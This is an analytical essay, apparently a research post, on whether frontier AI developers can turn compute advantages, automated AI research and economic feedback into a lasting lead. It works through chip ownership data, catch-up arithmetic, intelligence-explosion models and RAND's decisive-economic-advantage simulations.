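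Still, a country that depends on American chips would not necessarily have to obey Washington. If Washington stopped all chip sales to Seoul, South Korea could keep running its models on the chips it already has. It could also retaliate, since Korean companies make much of the memory that Nvidia needs. The embargo would mainly hurt South Korea's next generation of models. If AI progress were slow, the country would have several years to find alternatives, but if progress were very fast, its old chips might matter little within a year.

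China's place as the second power isn't fully secure either. It has researchers, companies and state backing, but its best-known open-weight developer still rents Nvidia chips from foreign data centres. For now, China is much less dependent than South Korea or Japan, and whether it becomes completely independent depends largely on Huawei.

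## Does concentrated computing power outweigh catching up?

A developer that copies a rival's model doesn't get the rival's computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese developers would match American models that year, but argued that the United States would keep an important advantage because it has far more AI chips, and more advanced ones.

A developer's supply of chips limits both how capable a model it can train and how many copies of that model it can run. A follower can get around much of the training limit by copying the leader's methods or outputs, but this doesn't increase the number of copies it can run.

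Suppose one copy of a model does the work of one engineer and takes up one chip. A leader with a million chips has a million AI engineers, and a follower with an equally good model and 100,000 chips has 100,000. If the follower halves the hardware each copy needs, it has 200,000, which is still a fifth of the leader's workforce. In reality one chip can serve many users at once, but that raises both numbers without changing the ratio.

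A tenth of the workforce may still produce more than a tenth of the results, because some jobs are hard to divide. But searching software for security flaws is easy to divide, since each copy can take a different program, so the leader's results there would grow almost in proportion to its number of copies.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated operations per second. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about five million, a quarter of the total, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

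All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the biggest American owners. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, so Chinese developers could use more than they owned. In an earlier count by location, also from Epoch AI, China had 15 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and the United States had about three-quarters.

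The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, recommendations or, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers had at their disposal:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
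|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Computing power is concentrated among a few developers rather than in one. Economists can measure this by squaring each company's share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. The answer would be 1 if one developer had everything and 5 if five had equal amounts. For the five in the table, it is about 4.5. The leader has less than three times as much computing power as the developer in fifth place, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

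These estimates are a year old, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock in December was new that year. At that rate, a company that started with no compute and bought half of one year's chips would end the year with a third of the world's total. Compute may therefore not stay as evenly distributed as it is today.

### Bigger sites and bigger budgets

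More recent data are available for the largest single sites. Of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, the five with the most compute in late 2026 had five different owners. For comparison, I have added a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
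| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Colossus 2 now has about 85 per cent as much compute as OpenAI used in total a year earlier, and 18 times as much as Horinger. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI notes that several companies have held it in turn. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the five largest sites planned for 2027 and 2028 are also for five different companies.

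Capital spending, which covers chips, buildings and other long-lived assets, shows a similar pattern. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, compared with $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Amazon, the biggest spender, accounts for about 30 per cent of the 2026 total. Governments that want national champions spend far less. South Korea's planned frontier budget is about $7 billion, which the four companies together would spend in three and a half days at the forecast rate.

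It isn't clear how many of them can sustain this spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Investors responded by cutting the four companies' value by almost $900 billion. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, nevertheless plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus sites in 2027, more than Amazon's entire forecast for 2026. If SpaceX can raise that money while its rivals have to cut back, compute could become much more concentrated within a year or two.

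### Where the supply narrows

Chip supply is more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, more than the world's stock at the end of 2025. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will probably ship about 880,000, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and it fits about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC, its main Chinese counterpart. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed for the finest patterns. Export controls keep those machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

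Memory is an even tighter limit for Huawei. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made stacks, its output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's usable supply of stacks in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

A finished chip then needs electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that getting power quickly matters more to the return on a data centre than energy prices or tax incentives. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as the leader in energy and dominant in critical raw materials, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing.

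Different companies in different countries control these bottlenecks. A developer that wanted to be the only controller would need TSMC, ASML and the memory makers to keep supplying it and stop supplying everyone else, unless it could win with the chips it already had. The bottlenecks make it hard for newcomers to build their own supply chain, but they also make the leading developers depend on companies that profit from selling to their rivals too.

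### Better algorithms help the follower and the leader

A follower that is short of chips may need fewer of them over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study what happens as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it. Training a system to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. They define "compute efficiency" as the performance a developer gets for its spending on training compute, and they argue that raising it has two effects.

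The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the developers with the biggest budgets. The advances that let a small laboratory train last year's best model also let the leader train something better.

Suppose a follower's compute stays at a tenth of what the leader has today, and better algorithms make each chip g times as productive every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where

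g^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log g.

This takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year and about 1.3 years if it rises sixfold. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

But if the leader's chips also become three times as productive each year, and it quadruples their number each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, it will have the equivalent of about 180 times its original compute after 2.1 years, when the follower has only just reached the leader's starting level.

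The gap can narrow when a task has what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them much, and followers can catch up completely. But Pilz and colleagues point out that large investors could still run more copies, or faster ones, after everyone's models had become equally good.

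Other conditions favour the leader. If a small improvement produces a completely new ability, the largest investors may have it to themselves for a while. In a lawsuit or a trading contest, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a lot. Leading developers also keep their best algorithms secret and design their own chips, so followers don't get every efficiency gain as soon as the leaders do.

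### Why real followers are faster

Open-weight developers have trailed by months, not by 1.3 to 2.1 years, so something else must be helping them. Part of the answer is that their compute grows as well. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute but both amounts quadruple every year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year when efficiency triples, and the wait becomes

log 10 / log 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

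| | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's compute doesn't grow | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Follower's compute quadruples yearly | 11 months | 9 months |

This is closer to the observed lags but still too long. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, a follower four months behind performs as if it had about 44 per cent of the leader's compute. Probably no Chinese developer owned that much. At the end of 2025, China's companies together owned about a million H100 equivalents for all purposes, while OpenAI alone used 1.7 million. Renting abroad narrows this difference but probably doesn't close it.

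Copying could explain much of the rest. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research, and Epoch AI estimates that most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower that already knows which experiments worked can skip many of them, and distillation can also reduce the compute needed for final training.

A leader with 1,000 units of compute might use 500 to serve customers, 400 for experiments and 100 to train its next model. A follower with 100 units could do an equally large training run, without better algorithms, by using all of them. But it would have no chips left for customers or experiments while it trained.

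A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute may therefore keep up on benchmarks, but once training is over it can still run only a tenth as many copies of its AI. Benchmarks can show a short lag even when compute is concentrated, because they don't measure how many copies each side can run.

The lag could also lengthen if everyone's compute grew more slowly. If it doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a follower that still had a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 15 months behind, rather than the 11 in the table.

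### Larger data centres, fewer owners?

In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak bases his worry about concentrated power on the scaling laws. If only a few organisations can afford the largest systems, they might capture all the economic value those systems produce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared advanced AI to "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Barak asks whether the company that owns the building or the AI itself would rule that country. He thinks even an AI aligned to human values would be close to a benevolent dictator if it decided who got what.

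The rising cost of hardware supports his argument. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems doubled every year. Five more years at that rate would make them 32 times as expensive, and very few organisations could afford them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) quantifies his worry. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 per cent and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world's total, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Once the two companies had absorbed most of the supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI infrastructure every year. Even if they reached 80 per cent, that compute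 would be divided between two companies rather than held by one, though two is still a small number.

### Landlords, rival chips and chip sellers

The best evidence against Barak's "default path" is that owners of computing power rent it to their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier mostly on other companies' machines. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a direct rival, for up to $15 billion a year. It also rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, so no single supplier can shut it down.

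But renting chips to a rival makes sense only if the rent is worth more than the advantage of using them. If SpaceXAI thought that another 300,000 H100 equivalents would put it permanently ahead of everyone, $15 billion would be too little rent for them. A follower may therefore be able to rent chips easily until it needs them most.

Rival chipmakers weaken Nvidia's hold on the market. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Google now sells those chips too, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) lists the sales among the reasons Google's cloud revenue doubled in the third quarter. In China, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), citing Bloomberg.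 That is a serious alternative to Nvidia but not a large one. Each chip performs about half as many operations as an H100, so the whole installation would roughly match Horinger.

A new chip design doesn't necessarily avoid the other bottlenecks. When analysts took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

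Chip sellers also have a reason to keep several customers in business. If one developer bought nearly all of Nvidia's chips, it could dictate prices, and it might later switch to chips of its own, as Google largely has. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to raise $95 billion by issuing securities, which helps a big customer keep buying. Still, customers don't have to be equally strong to pay for chips, so a market with one giant and four modest buyers might suit Nvidia well enough.

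These commercial interests would matter little if a government took over the allocation of chips. Five companies under American jurisdiction own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the US government could become by far the largest controller without buying or building anything. Those who rent compute would have little choice, since most of the companies they rent from are among those five.

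## Can AI that does AI research widen the lead?

A developer with plenty of chips can use some copies of its model to develop the next one. This is how recursive self-improvement would begin, and it might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

People often talk past each other because they use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), some apply the term whenever a model helps to improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. It is already happening by the loosest definition, but that tells us little about the lead, which depends on how strong the feedback is.

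### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. The paper concentrates on software, including algorithms, data and code, because a developer can use better software in further research almost at once, while better chips take years to manufacture and install. A "software intelligence explosion" is a runaway acceleration that comes from software improvements alone.

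The AI research workforce could grow very quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least several million of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

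The first AI systems able to do all of this work might be very expensive to run. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the cost to fall soon afterwards.

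### When it accelerates and when it fades

Improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The loop of AI improving AI accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and just over 1.1 months. Taken literally, the second case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, so some limit that the example leaves out would have to stop it.

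Economists summarise this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. The time each doubling takes, relative to the one before, is

2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 37 per cent less time.

The standard equation behind this, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out, is

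growth rate of efficiency = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ,

where A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. A large β means that ideas get harder to find quickly. A small λ means that extra researchers working at the same time add little, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/β is r.

A feedback loop that fades can still produce rapid progress at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

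### What a constant lag hides

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D months, and a follower always has what the leader had L months ago. The ratio between them is

2^(t/D) / 2^((t − L)/D) = 2^(L/D).

For a follower four months behind, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 |
| 2 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 16 |
| 2 weeks | about 256 |

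D shrinks as progress accelerates, but the lag L may shrink too, because followers can use AI researchers to copy faster. If both fall to a quarter of their former values, the ratio stays the same. Some delays are hard to shorten, though, such as waiting for the leader to release a model or for chips to arrive. For example, a four-month lag might consist of three months of work and one month of waiting. If everyone's research becomes four times faster, the work takes about three weeks but the wait still takes a month, so the lag falls to 1.75 months. D falls from four months to one, so the ratio rises from 2 to 2^1.75, or about 3.4.

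These ratios also depend on the scale. A four-month lag is a ratio of about 1.7 on Mozilla's measure of task length and a gap of nearly five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For its calculations, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of this index, which turns those five points into a ratio of more than 100. Neither ratio measures relative power, because a model that can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival can might win nearly every contest against it or hardly more than it would without that advantage, depending on the contest.

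### Millidge's doubts

Beren Millidge thinks one AI can pull away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up, so L/D in the formula above has to be large. Otherwise the leader completes only a few rounds of improvement before its rival starts the same process. If both then improve at the same steady rate, the ratio of their capabilities stops growing.

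Early writers on self-improving AI could take this condition for granted because they imagined machines that think as fast as a processor runs and double their abilities within seconds or hours. Today's models produce a few thousand tokens per second at most, and training a successor often takes three to six months. A developer with a four-month lead might therefore finish at most one successor before its rival reaches the level the developer started from.

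Chan and colleagues also list long training runs as a possible bottleneck, but they note that a developer can keep improving a model after its main training run, and that more efficient training reaches a given level of capability sooner. Millidge accepts that the software around a model can improve much faster than the model itself, and that future systems might learn continuously, as people do. Nobody knows how far such improvements can go without a new training run.

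Millidge also notes that the scaling laws are power laws, so each further drop in a model's error requires multiplying the resources used. He suspects that steady percentage gains in algorithmic efficiency have likewise depended on an exponentially growing research field, which he takes as a sign of diminishing returns.

He is right about that, but diminishing returns don't necessarily make the loop fade. Suppose research effort doubles every year and efficiency triples. Each improvement takes more effort than the last, yet r is log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. Once AI supplies the effort, the efficiency gains provide more than the extra effort needed. Whether the loop fades depends on how the two growth rates compare.

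Millidge's main counterexample is Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. As far as he knew, the hardware industry had sustained this without exponential growth in staff and investment. However, Chan and colleagues include computer hardware among the fields that needed substantially more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. His doubts are therefore somewhat better supported than he thought.

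His last reason is that chips and electricity take months or years to add, however clever the AI is. This limits growth that depends on new hardware, but a software intelligence explosion would use the hardware developers already have, so it would depend on whether they have enough.

### Would scarce compute stop it?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers would be much less useful if they had to queue for chips.

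The estimates that support an explosion mostly don't account for this. Forethought relies on Epoch AI's figures, which measure effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate of r is 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

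Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a model of research in which compute has twice the weight of labour:

research = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3).

If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the automated workforce multiplies research by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26 per cent. This cuts the effective value of r to a third, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, so the loop would fade quickly.

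Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This holds if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, each experiment needs more compute as the frontier advances. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available would rule out a software intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grew in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't think anyone knows whether it does.

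Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace compute. In their basic model the two were substitutes, so more labour could make up for a shortage of chips. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, the two became complements, so a shortage of one made the other less useful. The same data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether experiments are assumed to grow with frontier models. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

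Scarce compute might prevent an explosion without helping followers much. Suppose a leader can run ten times as many experiments as its rival, and progress depends only on experiments. If neither copied the other, the standard equation implies that the leader's software would eventually be 10^r times as efficient as its rival's, or ten times if r is 1. The ratio would then stop growing, but a tenfold advantage is still large.

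### Two estimates from autumn 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research, r, is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 measures how strongly the ECI responds to algorithmic efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. With these values, the condition requires each additional ECI point to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

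They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model of early 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gain, and people's work is only part of what research needs, so 9 per cent is generous. On these figures the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

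They also think it is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points can hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, it would have averaged about 15 per cent per point, right at the threshold. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the authors, wrote in METR's note that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But they think research effort has probably grown much faster than threefold a year recently, which would make r lower and the threshold higher. Their conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself is a reasonable best guess, but a few plausible changes to the inputs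 would reverse it.

On 27 October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published a different kind of estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli objects that the usual models assume that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. This would mean that some number of first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

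Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, with less computing power for each.

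The central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each has to exceed 1. The range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the true chance could be lower.

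Even an explosion in this sense can start slowly. If r is 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly Forethought's estimate of the recent pace, the pace would take more than five years to double. If the first doubling takes one month, the pace would double in about 11 months. For followers, the loop's starting speed matters as much as whether r is slightly above or below 1.

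Formal models can also make guesses look like measurements. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. Tadepalli's and Cunningham's teams use more data, but the companies still haven't published the most useful figures.

### What the developers report

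Most of the evidence that AI already does AI research comes from AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures below.

| Measure | Reported change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
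| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs models for internal coding | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain according to technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers whom METR surveyed |

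The trend is steep, but most of these figures measure how much developers use AI, not how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26 per cent is work that people would otherwise have done themselves. If they now spend that time on the remaining 74 per cent, they get through it

1/0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. That is a useful gain, but far less than the eightfold increase in code might suggest. Some of the extra code may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

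AI's judgement about research has also improved. Anthropic compared Claude with its own researchers on choosing the next step in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. If that result holds outside Anthropic, it weakens the argument that people will remain necessary for their research taste. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

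An outside test produced less impressive results. METR studied a public project in which contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further one per cent took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. By March 2026, AI agents had made only small contributions to the project. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each in compute to improve on a record from that month. The project was already highly optimised, which makes it a hard test, but frontier developers also have to find improvements after the easy ones are gone.

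### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose two developers go through the same process of automated research, one 120 days after the other. The first doubling takes 30 days, in line with Forethought's rough guess of a month or two once AI does all the research. They have the same number of chips and don't copy each other. The leader's advantage in software then depends on r:

| r | Advantage when the follower starts | Advantage six months later |
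|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 1.07 | 20 times | 69 times |
| 3 | The leader has already reached whatever limit stops the process | Depends on that limit |

If r is below 1, the leader's advantage peaks when the follower starts and then shrinks, but if r is above 1, it keeps growing until something else stops it. The two cases look alike at first. Even when r is below 1, the leader briefly has a more than sevenfold advantage, and whether that is enough depends on what the leader can do with it before it shrinks.

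The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely, at least in the near term, to speed up work that computers can check quickly, such as coding and mathematics, than work that depends on slow experiments or human judgement. They also expect temporary spurts, because some parts of the process have limited room for improvement. Code that already runs at half a chip's maximum speed can get only twice as fast, so a leader whose AI was good at little besides speeding up code would soon have to wait for progress elsewhere. A follower could catch up in the meantime, much as followers did after OpenAI's first reasoning models.

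Copying would reduce the ratios in the table, but it could become harder once AI does AI research, because a leader can keep its best research model private and use it to help develop its successor. Rivals could still hire the leader's staff or steal the model's weights. A stolen automated researcher would be unusually valuable because it could start improving itself on the thief's own chips.

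## Can economic feedback make a head start permanent?

Even if automated research never leads to runaway progress, a leader could stay ahead by earning more than its rivals, spending the money on chips and using the chips to earn even more. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma (2026), models when this happens. A decisive economic advantage (DEA) is a self-reinforcing lead. The leader's income and productivity move further ahead of the follower's, and short of a large outside shock, the follower can't afford any response that would restore the balance in time to matter.

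A DEA is only a gap in resources, and Sytsma leaves open whether a leader would or could turn it into Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The model assumes that AI does what its operators intend and that it can replace human workers in every job.

### How a lead grows or fades

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which could be countries or alliances. It tracks how far ahead the leader is in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does), hardware (how much AI it can run) and ordinary capital, such as factories. Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the two are level and 0.5 means the leader is about 65 per cent ahead.

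The technology gap changes for three reasons. The leader has a temporary head start, the existing gap may shrink or grow by itself, and the leader learns from using more AI than the follower:

change in technology gap per year = φ + λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap.

Here φ is the head start, which eventually fades, and β is how much the leader learns from deployment. The model counts only deployment that the leader has the hardware to run. If λx is negative, copying closes the gap. At λx = −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI, and the gap widens even without deployment.

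The deployment gap follows a similar rule. Better technology widens it at a rate ρ, while imitation and saturated markets shrink it at a rate λz. Even if λx and λz are both negative, so that each gap would close by itself, the two can keep each other open. This happens when

β × ρ > λx × λz.

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, which would halve each gap in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01, so the lead fades. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

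When chips are scarce, another loop takes over. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. If μ is how strongly income feeds into hardware and λh is how quickly a hardware gap closes by itself, this loop widens the lead when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

The faster investors build the factories and other ordinary capital that better technology justifies, the sooner a technology gap becomes an income gap. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but it can't stabilise a feedback loop that is already amplifying the leader's advantage.

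### Half the runs end in a hundredfold gap

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 500 simulations for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital, 4,000 in total. Each simulation covered 20 years.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below hundredfold | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
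| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap in income per person, which the model measures, would be extraordinary. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open one in 20 years. Even then, a follower with four times the leader's population would have a twenty-fifth of the leader's total income.

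Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing AI progress. Another 80 relied on reinvestment in hardware, and two on the development flywheel alone. In a shorter post with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

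The flywheel's condition is easy to meet with the values Sytsma drew. At the midpoint of each range, counting only the negative part of the range for λx, β × ρ is 0.25 and λx × λz is about 0.03. But runs that start this way typically reach their hardware limits as deployment grows, and the lead then depends on how fast income buys more chips. Concentrated hardware therefore seems to matter more in this model than having the most users.

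### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight draws are positive. Any positive value makes progress self-reinforcing and widens the gap, so much of the headline result follows from the range he chose for this parameter.

It is possible to undo this roughly. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 did, which is about 5 per cent. Somebody who thinks λx is positive with probability p should then expect a hundredfold gap with probability

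0.78 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p).

This is about 20 per cent if p is 0.2 and about 42 per cent if p is 0.5, assuming the other ranges are reasonable. The chance of an intelligence explosion is the wrong number for p, because progress can accelerate while λx stays negative if AI speeds up research for both sides and the follower copies quickly enough.

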